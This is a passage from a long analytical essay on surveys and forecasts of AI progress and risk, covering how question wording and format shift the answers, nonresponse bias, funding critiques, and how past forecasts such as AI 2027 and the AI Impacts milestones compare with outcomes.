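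Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP paper, answered Bouchard that people can reasonably dispute whether automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. He agreed that wording matters and may well have had an effect here. He did not explain how the two might differ, but a head teacher's job offers a possible example. A head teacher draws up timetables, chairs meetings and calms angry parents, and a machine might do each of these better than any person if given it as a separate assignment. But the job also requires noticing which of them matters this morning and remembering what happened last year. Someone who thinks of a task as a separate assignment with a clear beginning and end could sensibly expect machines to master all tasks long before all jobs.

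The weakness of this defence is that human workers also notice and remember things, so "every task" ought to include doing so. But the answers depend on how respondents understood the questions. If many of them understood "task" narrowly, the gap reflects a real difference between the two things they had in mind.

Whether or not high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are the same event, 2047 is not a reliable date to give for the end of human work. If they are the same, the researchers gave two incompatible dates for it, and 2047 is no better supported than 2116. If they are different, 2047 is the date for something weaker than machines that can replace every worker.

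Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own areas of AI had covered since they began working in them. For example, if someone has worked in computer vision for ten years and thinks the field covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from the 93 for full automation of labour (FAOL). This does not clearly support the earlier date, because each answer concerned a single area, and human-level vision could arrive long before a machine that does everything. The projection also leaves out any acceleration, which would bring the date closer.

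### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also randomly assigns people to one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they name years for given probabilities, and in the fixed-years format, they give probabilities for given years. The definition, condition and lead-in are the same for both groups, so both are forecasting the same event.

The format of the question still makes a large difference. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, in 2040. Others were asked to name the probability for a given year, which is called the fixed-years format, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years, until 2057. Grace and colleagues also found later dates in the fixed-years format in 2016 and 2022.

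The pattern also holds for ordinary jobs. Adamczewski found in the raw answers about retail salespeople that the median person in the fixed-years format gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of people put the 50% chance at that year or earlier.

The surveys don't show why this happens, but the formats invite different reasoning. Asking for the year of a 90% chance presupposes that such a year exists, so a doubter has to write "never" or a very large number. In the fixed-years format, the same doubter can enter low percentages. The set periods may also influence respondents, because a list that runs to 40 or 50 years suggests that the organisers consider dates that far away realistic.

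The gap between tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) appears within both formats, so the format effect does not explain it, but the two effects add up. People asked to name years for HLMI gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance, while people asked for probabilities of FAOL gave a median chance of 10% after 50 years. A writer could therefore use answers from the same population in the same month to report that human-level machines are as likely as not by the early 2040s, or that they are unlikely by the early 2070s.

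Wording affects comparisons between rounds much less than it affects the dates themselves, probably because a particular wording shifts the answers in a similar way each time. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also found statistically significant shifts towards earlier dates for both HLMI and FAOL when they compared only people given the fixed-probabilities format.

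### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. According to Bouchard, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

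Grace and colleagues describe the same finding as a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude, which matches Bouchard's account, but they say the question was about existential risk from AI, while Bouchard names no cause. They also identify the respondents as college graduates from the general public, although the result is sometimes quoted as if it came from AI researchers or professional forecasters.

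The experiment changed the unit and added examples, such as the odds of a lightning strike, at the same time, so it can't show which had more effect. Both probably change people's answers. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible will often write 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, because smaller numbers require decimals. Shown the odds of a lightning strike, the same person will often write one in several million. That doesn't make the lower answer more accurate, since how often lightning strikes people has no bearing on how AI will behave.

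It is unclear whether the result applies to experts. Grace and colleagues think their respondents may show a similar effect, but that quantitative training and knowledge of AI may make it smaller. They also note that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome, even though such people have more practice with small probabilities. This is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

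In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in four differently worded questions, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged only from 38% to 51%. This agreement doesn't show whether answering in percentages inflates small risks, because respondents answered all four questions in percentages and any inflation would have affected them all.

The format seems to affect answers even among those four. Everyone divided 100% between five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. About half of them also answered the general question on extinction or disempowerment, where the mean was 16.2%. The first question assumes that HLMI will exist, so we would expect its mean to be higher. The answers could still be consistent, since a weaker AI might cause a disaster, or a respondent might not call disempowerment extremely bad. A simpler explanation is that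 people who have no idea tend to write 50%, which is harder to do when they must also give four other outcomes a share. The median was 5% on both questions, so whatever the cause, it mainly affected the high answers.

Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold difference to support a complaint about LEAP's progress scenarios. Murphy objected that this confused the general effect of wording with the special problem of measuring very low probabilities. He has a point, because ratios can become this large only near zero. A 50% chance can at most double. The extinction experiment moved the median by 5 percentage points, while asking about occupations instead of tasks lowered the median chance within 20 years by 28 points, from 30% to 2%. The extinction experiment is therefore a serious reason for caution about extinction estimates of a few per cent, but a much weaker reason for caution about a 50% date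 for HLMI. Murphy added that LEAP includes its own tests of framing, whose results are still to come and should be more informative about experts.

### How to quote a date

Most writers who report a date from these surveys give the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and leave out the later one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint of the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts has also left out the FAOL date, and its post *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes its headline date as "biasedly" excluding the answers on FAOL.

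Adamczewski suggests, with only moderate confidence, pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight. For 2023 this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates rather than the 50% date, so that readers see a range. One objection is that respondents were never asked the question the pooled figure would answer, and that if tasks and occupations really are different, the figure describes neither. He replies that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, which differ by a factor of two, and that people who are given two headline dates will choose the one they like. Both points are fair, but pooling also hides how easily the wording changes the answer, which is the experiment's most useful finding.

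It is usually better to give both dates and briefly say what each question asked. For the latest round, a newspaper could write: "In late 2024, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but researchers asked about every occupation gave 2098." If there is room for only one figure, the pooled range is less misleading than the HLMI date alone.

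Which question to use also depends on the reader's purpose. Either can show whether opinion has shifted, as long as the reader compares answers to the same question in both years. Someone preparing for an early arrival needs the 10% dates more than the 50% dates. In 2023 the two questions gave 10% dates of 2027 and 2037, close enough that the choice of wording would change few plans.

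## Who answers the surveys and who does not

A carefully worded question can still give a misleading result if the people who answer it hold different views from those who don't. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias. It could be large in the AI Impacts surveys, because about nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply.

### How AI Impacts finds its respondents

AI Impacts writes to authors individually instead of asking for volunteers. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published the year before at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 92% of these people. For the 2022 survey, they wrote to only a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML because they split the addresses with another survey.

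AI Impacts describes the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. It also pays respondents, partly to attract people with no special interest in the subject. In 2023 it first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), Katja Grace wrote that she had also tried $100 and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate.

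Each respondent sees only a random part of the questionnaire, so the survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, for example, each person estimated dates for four of the 39 concrete tasks. According to AI Impacts, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the small number of answers per question is mostly due to this design and not, as some critics have thought, to people skipping questions. Because the questions are assigned at random, the few hundred people who answer a given one are a fair sample of all respondents, though not necessarily of all researchers.

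| Survey held in | Invitations | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2023 row leaves out 1,607 addresses that did not work. Including them lowers the response rate to 14%, which may be the fairer comparison with 2024. The 2024 rate is approximate because both figures used to calculate it include people whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake.

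These rates are ordinary for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would be expected to get only around 10%. A survey with an ordinary response rate can still be heavily biased, and one commenter on Grace's post pointed out that some leading medical journals want a rate of at least 60%.

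### What the missing replies could change

Portfolio reports that 1,489 people answered one of the three questions on extinction or disempowerment in 2024, and that 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%. Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and x the unknown share of non-respondents who would have done so. The true share among everyone invited is then

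rs + (1 − r)x

With a response rate of r = 0.10 and a share s = 0.51 of respondents giving 10% or more, the true share is 0.051 + 0.9x, where x is the share of non-respondents who would have given 10% or more. The true share is about 5% if none of them would have, and about 95% if all of them would have. Without an assumption about non-respondents, we can learn almost nothing from the survey about researchers as a whole. Even with the 60% response rate that the medical journals ask for, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

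The extremes are far-fetched, though. For the true share to be 5%, every researcher with this level of concern must have replied, along with only about one in 19 of the others. A more useful calculation assumes that concerned researchers were k times as likely to reply as the rest. If their true share is p, concerned and unconcerned respondents appear in the ratio kp to 1 − p. Setting this equal to the observed ratio of s to 1 − s and solving for p gives

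p = s / [s + k(1 − s)]

If concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply as others (k = 3), the concerned share of all researchers, p, would be 0.51 / (0.51 + 3 × 0.49), or about 26%. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 258 would be concerned. About 20% of them would reply, compared with 6.6% of the other 742. That would give 51 replies from concerned researchers and 49 from others, matching the 51% in the survey.

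| How likely concerned researchers were to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| One and a half times as likely | 41% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Two thirds as likely | 61% |

The safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the threefold case in the same discussion, using the 2023 results, and found it implausible. People decided whether to take part after reading an invitation about AI progress, which gives someone worried about extinction only a weak reason to reply. The largest differences he saw between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were about 1.5-fold. He thought differences of opinion could realistically have an effect of that size too, in either direction.

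His reasoning is persuasive for 2023 but a little less so for 2024. The 2023 results made headlines around the world in January 2024, so more of the researchers invited to the next survey could have guessed that it would ask about extinction. That might have attracted worried people or put off sceptical ones. A twofold difference now seems possible, and a cautious reader could put the true share between a third and three fifths, which even at the low end is a large minority of the field.

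Nonresponse distorts trends less than levels, because a constant bias affects every round in the same way. But the response rate fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024, so the bias may have changed. About 47% of answers to the three extinction questions were at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. A 20% rise in concerned researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to other researchers', would be enough to produce the whole increase.

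### Checks for bias in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts checked whether alarming questions had made people leave the survey, and found that 95% of those who answered anything got to the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the last mentioned extinction. These figures leave little room for bias from people who disliked the questions. Most nonparticipants, about 15,000 people, never opened the survey, so they could have reacted only to the invitation or to what they knew of the organisers.

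The organisers also looked up the gender, education and other details of many non-respondents. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women made up only about a tenth of those invited, so even if their share of high answers differed from men's by 20 percentage points, correcting for their lower response rate would move the overall figure by less than one percentage point. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would make the results slightly more alarming.

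The most informative check uses respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part to spread a warning. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% median, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical in every way. Someone can be vaguely uneasy about AI, and a little more willing to answer questions about it, without having thought much about the subject.

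Grace and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample and found very similar opinions. Adding four venues in 2023 therefore can't account for much of the twelve-year shift in the HLMI date since the previous survey.

None of these checks can measure the opinions of people who never replied. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the dates too early. People who expect a lot of AI progress might well be more interested in a survey about it. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's, but the disappointing result with $100 makes it doubtful that money alone would persuade the remaining non-respondents.

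*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect can be when people choose to attend because of the topic. People at an event at Harvard University were asked nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts used in 2023. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI Impacts' respondents. Developments in the two years between the surveys and small changes to the question may explain part of the gap, but most people with no interest in AI risk would not have attended.

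### Funding and the choice of questions

Some researchers are more concerned about who ran the survey than about who answered it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with its resources and increasingly sees AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The critics suspect that this connection biases the survey towards alarming results.

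Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. He thought such vague scenarios drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

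Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a serious concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She added that she had written at length about the counterarguments to AI risk, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people assume. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please anyone because funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the survey's budget goes to payments intended to reduce bias.

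The second part of that reply is stronger than the first. If funders who worry about extinction readily fund surveys about it, they influence which questions researchers answer, even when nobody tries to please them. This can explain why there are many published estimates of the chance of extinction and few of, say, the chance that AI entrenches a dictatorship. It doesn't explain why half the respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction at 10% or more when they could have answered zero.

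The question could still have influenced the answers, since asking for the probability of an outcome implies that it is worth estimating. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues provides a partial check. It asked researchers who publish on computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. The survey reached only about 5% of its target population and didn't ask how probable such a catastrophe was, but the result suggests that the concern isn't limited to responses to AI Impacts' questionnaire.

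Dietterich's complaint about the assumption that HLMI will exist is fair for the question on HLMI's long-run effects. Answers to that question are not evidence about whether HLMI will ever exist. The three extinction questions don't make this assumption, so a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could give a lower probability.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample. She ignored her invitation and thought busy senior people would often do the same, so the respondents would skew junior. Junior authors did reply more often, but seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. She also noted that the six venues include no conference devoted to AI ethics. This is an objection to AI Impacts' idea of an expert, because adding such conferences would change the population that the survey describes.

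### Half give 10%, yet 3% name it first

Critics often contrast AI Impacts with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on an online preprint archive. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 replies. Their sample covers a broader group than the six venues do, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

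O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only those whose answers were analysed. By that same method, AI Impacts' own rate in 2024 would be 8%. Both surveys therefore have the weakness of a low response rate, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to reply probably don't represent the field perfectly.

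The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Only 3.4% of answers were about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues take this to mean that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

A question about the biggest worry doesn't measure how likely people think the other dangers are, so the same researcher can count towards the 51% in one survey and the 97% in the other. The answers were split among more than forty topics, so no single worry could get a large share unless most researchers agreed about it.

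The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, although the real total is probably lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. A broader category might have put fears about advanced AI near the top of the list.

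Where the two surveys ask about similar things, they agree fairly well. AI Impacts' respondents also worried most about false information. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% thought its spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the question did not define, is inevitable. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers regard AI as just another technology, though someone could call AGI inevitable and still expect it to take 200 years.

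A government choosing which present-day harm to deal with first would learn more from the open question. Someone deciding whether to take any precautions against extinction needs the probabilities, because a risk can justify precautions even when people worry much more about something else, as when homeowners with a mortgage to worry about still insure against fire.

### Who counts as an expert

A researcher who has published at one of the six venues knows how AI systems work, but may have spent years on a narrow problem such as recognising objects in video. Few respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research rather than forecasting.

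Staff of the companies that build the most advanced models have an advantage because they see those models months before outsiders do. The 2024 organisers think they probably reached too few of them, because the companies now publish less at the six venues. Their absence has little effect on a simple headcount. If frontier staff were 5% of the field and all of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, including them would raise the share of respondents giving that answer in 2024 from 51% to 53%. Their absence matters much more to a reader who thinks one person with access to an unreleased model knows more than twenty people without it.

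Some of these insiders have spoken publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Coxon was describing his colleagues' opinions, and there is no random sample of frontier staff to check his account against. People who publish warnings are likely to be more worried than those who quietly keep working.

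Employees of AI companies own shares or depend on their employer's success. This gives them a motive to exaggerate what AI will soon do, and also to play down its dangers, which attract regulators. Coxon accused his former employers of understating the power of what they were building, so we can't assume that companies always exaggerate. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI risk. Their financial interest may explain this, or they may know the systems better.

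People outside the companies have interests too. An organisation that works on catastrophic risk raises money more easily if donors think the risk is high. Researchers who study bias in present-day systems compete with such organisations for funds and attention. Academics may be slow to accept that a large company has solved the problem they built their careers on, though they also benefit when excitement about AI brings in grants.

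Statements that go against a person's interests therefore deserve extra weight. Resigning from a leading AI company is expensive, so money is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. In other cases, a person's interests are a reason to check their argument rather than dismiss it. Christiano, for example, defended the survey against the charge of a large bias. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He may have wanted the survey to be right, but his defence rests on the invitation and response rates, which a sceptic can examine.

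Many of the questions also call for knowledge that AI researchers lack. Economists know more about how quickly businesses adopt a new technology and how that affects wages, and superforecasters have practice in turning vague impressions into probabilities, though neither group has any special insight into whether the next training method will work. On questions about society, a panel such as LEAP, which includes all three groups, therefore has an advantage over a survey of conference authors.

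Choosing people for their knowledge of a danger creates another problem, because those who study it most closely were often worried before they started. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists in existential risk gave a median chance of 4.75% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The figure for AI specialists was 3%, and Grace and colleagues give 2% for experts on nuclear weapons and pathogens. People may become more concerned as they learn about the subject, or concerned people may choose to study it, and the ranking fits both explanations equally well. The differences between the groups are also small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the AI specialists alone runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

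## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

The dates that some old forecasts gave for human-level machines have passed, and so have many dates for narrower milestones, such as writing a school essay or reaching a given score on a mathematics test. Those forecasts can be compared with what happened, but nobody can yet score a forecast that gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2050.

### Early optimism and receding dates

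The best-known failed forecasts came from founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but they still can't do all of it.

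People remember these predictions because they failed badly, so they may not represent what most researchers thought. Donald Michie's 1972 poll is a fairer test. About a third of his respondents expected a computer with adult human intelligence in 20 years, and they were wrong by 1992. Another third said 50 years, and they were wrong by 2022. Only those who answered "more than 50 years" have not been proved wrong. Michie didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell how confident any of them were.

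Later surveys did collect probabilities, and a few of the early dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of a stricter version by 2025. Neither happened, but this is hardly evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

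Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks it against 32 milestones that AI Impacts asked researchers about in both 2016 and 2022. The forecast dates would have stayed the same if opinions had been stable, or moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same number of years. The median date moved three years later. Twelve of the 32 dates moved later by five years or more, while five moved earlier, including the date for proving a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal, which moved 29 years earlier.

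A forecast date can recede without the forecaster having made a mistake. If someone thinks each year brings a 2% chance of a breakthrough, whatever has happened before, the wait for a 50% chance is ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 years. After a decade without a breakthrough the wait is still 34 years, so the date has moved ten years later. This does not explain the receding milestone dates well, because AI came visibly closer to many of the milestones between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date, by contrast, has moved earlier in each round of the AI Impacts series.

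### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

Alexander also graded the milestones in 2023. The table lists ten of them, with the year by which the median respondent gave each a 50% chance of being reached. The outcome in the last row comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

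| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Happened | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Alexander |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Beat an expert at easily googled factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | Alexander |
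| Answer well where no answer is definitely correct | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
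| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest | Todd |

The 2016 respondents seem to have forecast impressively well. Alexander counts six milestones that came earlier than they forecast and six that came later. His table seems to contain eight late ones, if one includes a milestone that came half a year late and five that AI had still not reached after the forecast date. On either count, the forecasts showed little bias up to 2023.

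The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they forecast and none came later, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey opened. Alexander considers whether respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, but he finds the same error on milestones AI hadn't yet reached. By his grading, ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

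The count of nine forecasts that were too late and none that were too early still exaggerates the bias. The earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so none of their forecasts could have proved too early by 2023. Anyone who grades forecasts before most of their dates have arrived will mainly find events that happened sooner than expected.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, and would have chosen the same number whenever they were asked. For tasks that seemed moderately hard, they predicted five to ten years in 2016 and again in 2022. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that AI became able to do many of those tasks about when they predicted.

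The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual timing was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected Angry Birds first, but AI had still not mastered it in 2023, while the theorem they had forecast for 2037 came at least eleven years early. They also expected machines to handle laundry before mathematics, so the list would have misled a government that used it to guess which kinds of work machines would affect first.

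### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it reached through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected it.

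| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
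| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. That is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but a little generous for OSWorld, where Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close based on a best known score of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. Some forecasters said they expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores, which may be why the group's Cybench forecast was twenty points too low.

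Forecasters did worse on dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates its own models for several kinds of risk, and the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average Brier penalty is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. Still, the largest miss was on how much a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon, which many people would most want to foresee.

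Forecasters also greatly underestimated revenue. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so the outdated starting figure explains only part of the error.

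Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Nine in ten of all the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so "later" mostly means the 2030s. We can't infer from this how accurate someone who expects HLMI in 2090 would have been.

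### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published a broader comparison in October 2026. He argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, that experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd's best evidence is FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. AI scored 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. He was more optimistic about 2030 than most of the panel, but his forecast was still more than three years too slow. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the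 end of 2026, well above the average of any group. AI scored 53% a year before that date.

Todd has a stake in finding that almost everyone was too cautious, because it vindicates him. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he grades himself harshly. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred.

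Todd's choice of questions matters more than his motives. He mainly used his own past forecasts, mostly of test scores and revenue, so the comparison isn't a representative sample of what people predicted about AI. He also graded some forecasts for December 2026 in October, when AI could already have passed a forecast but it was too early to say it had fallen short. His headline leaves out the economy, where he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. The forecasts for FrontierMath were still wrong by years.

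He gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that he thought about gains in test scores as percentage points instead of ratios. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the number of problems an AI can solve. If the score keeps doubling every year, it passes 30% three years later, when someone who adds two points a year would expect 10%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but this is a good explanation of why people underestimate progress on a test in its early stages.

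Todd judges company leaders more generously than his own estimate warrants. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. A promise that could take three times as long as stated is a substantial miss, although a superforecaster whose forecast on mathematics was three or four years too late also made a large error.

### The pace of AI 2027

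In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each number in *AI 2027*, their scenario for the AI Futures Project, with what happened. By their main measure, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared and reached $500 billion in October. The growth took about six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, at roughly $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

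The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. There are also two possible results for coding ability, because the curve the group published contained an error. Coding ability grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of the model they intended.

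At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from automated programming to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates than this simple scaling gives because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The scenario was too fast, but much closer to what happened than most forecasts from early 2025. Its authors' median dates were later than the scenario's, so the slower pace of 2025 was roughly what they expected. One of the measures that lagged may since have caught up. In February they judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. After METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this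 measure was several months ahead of the scenario, at least at that company.

### LEAP's forecast of time horizons

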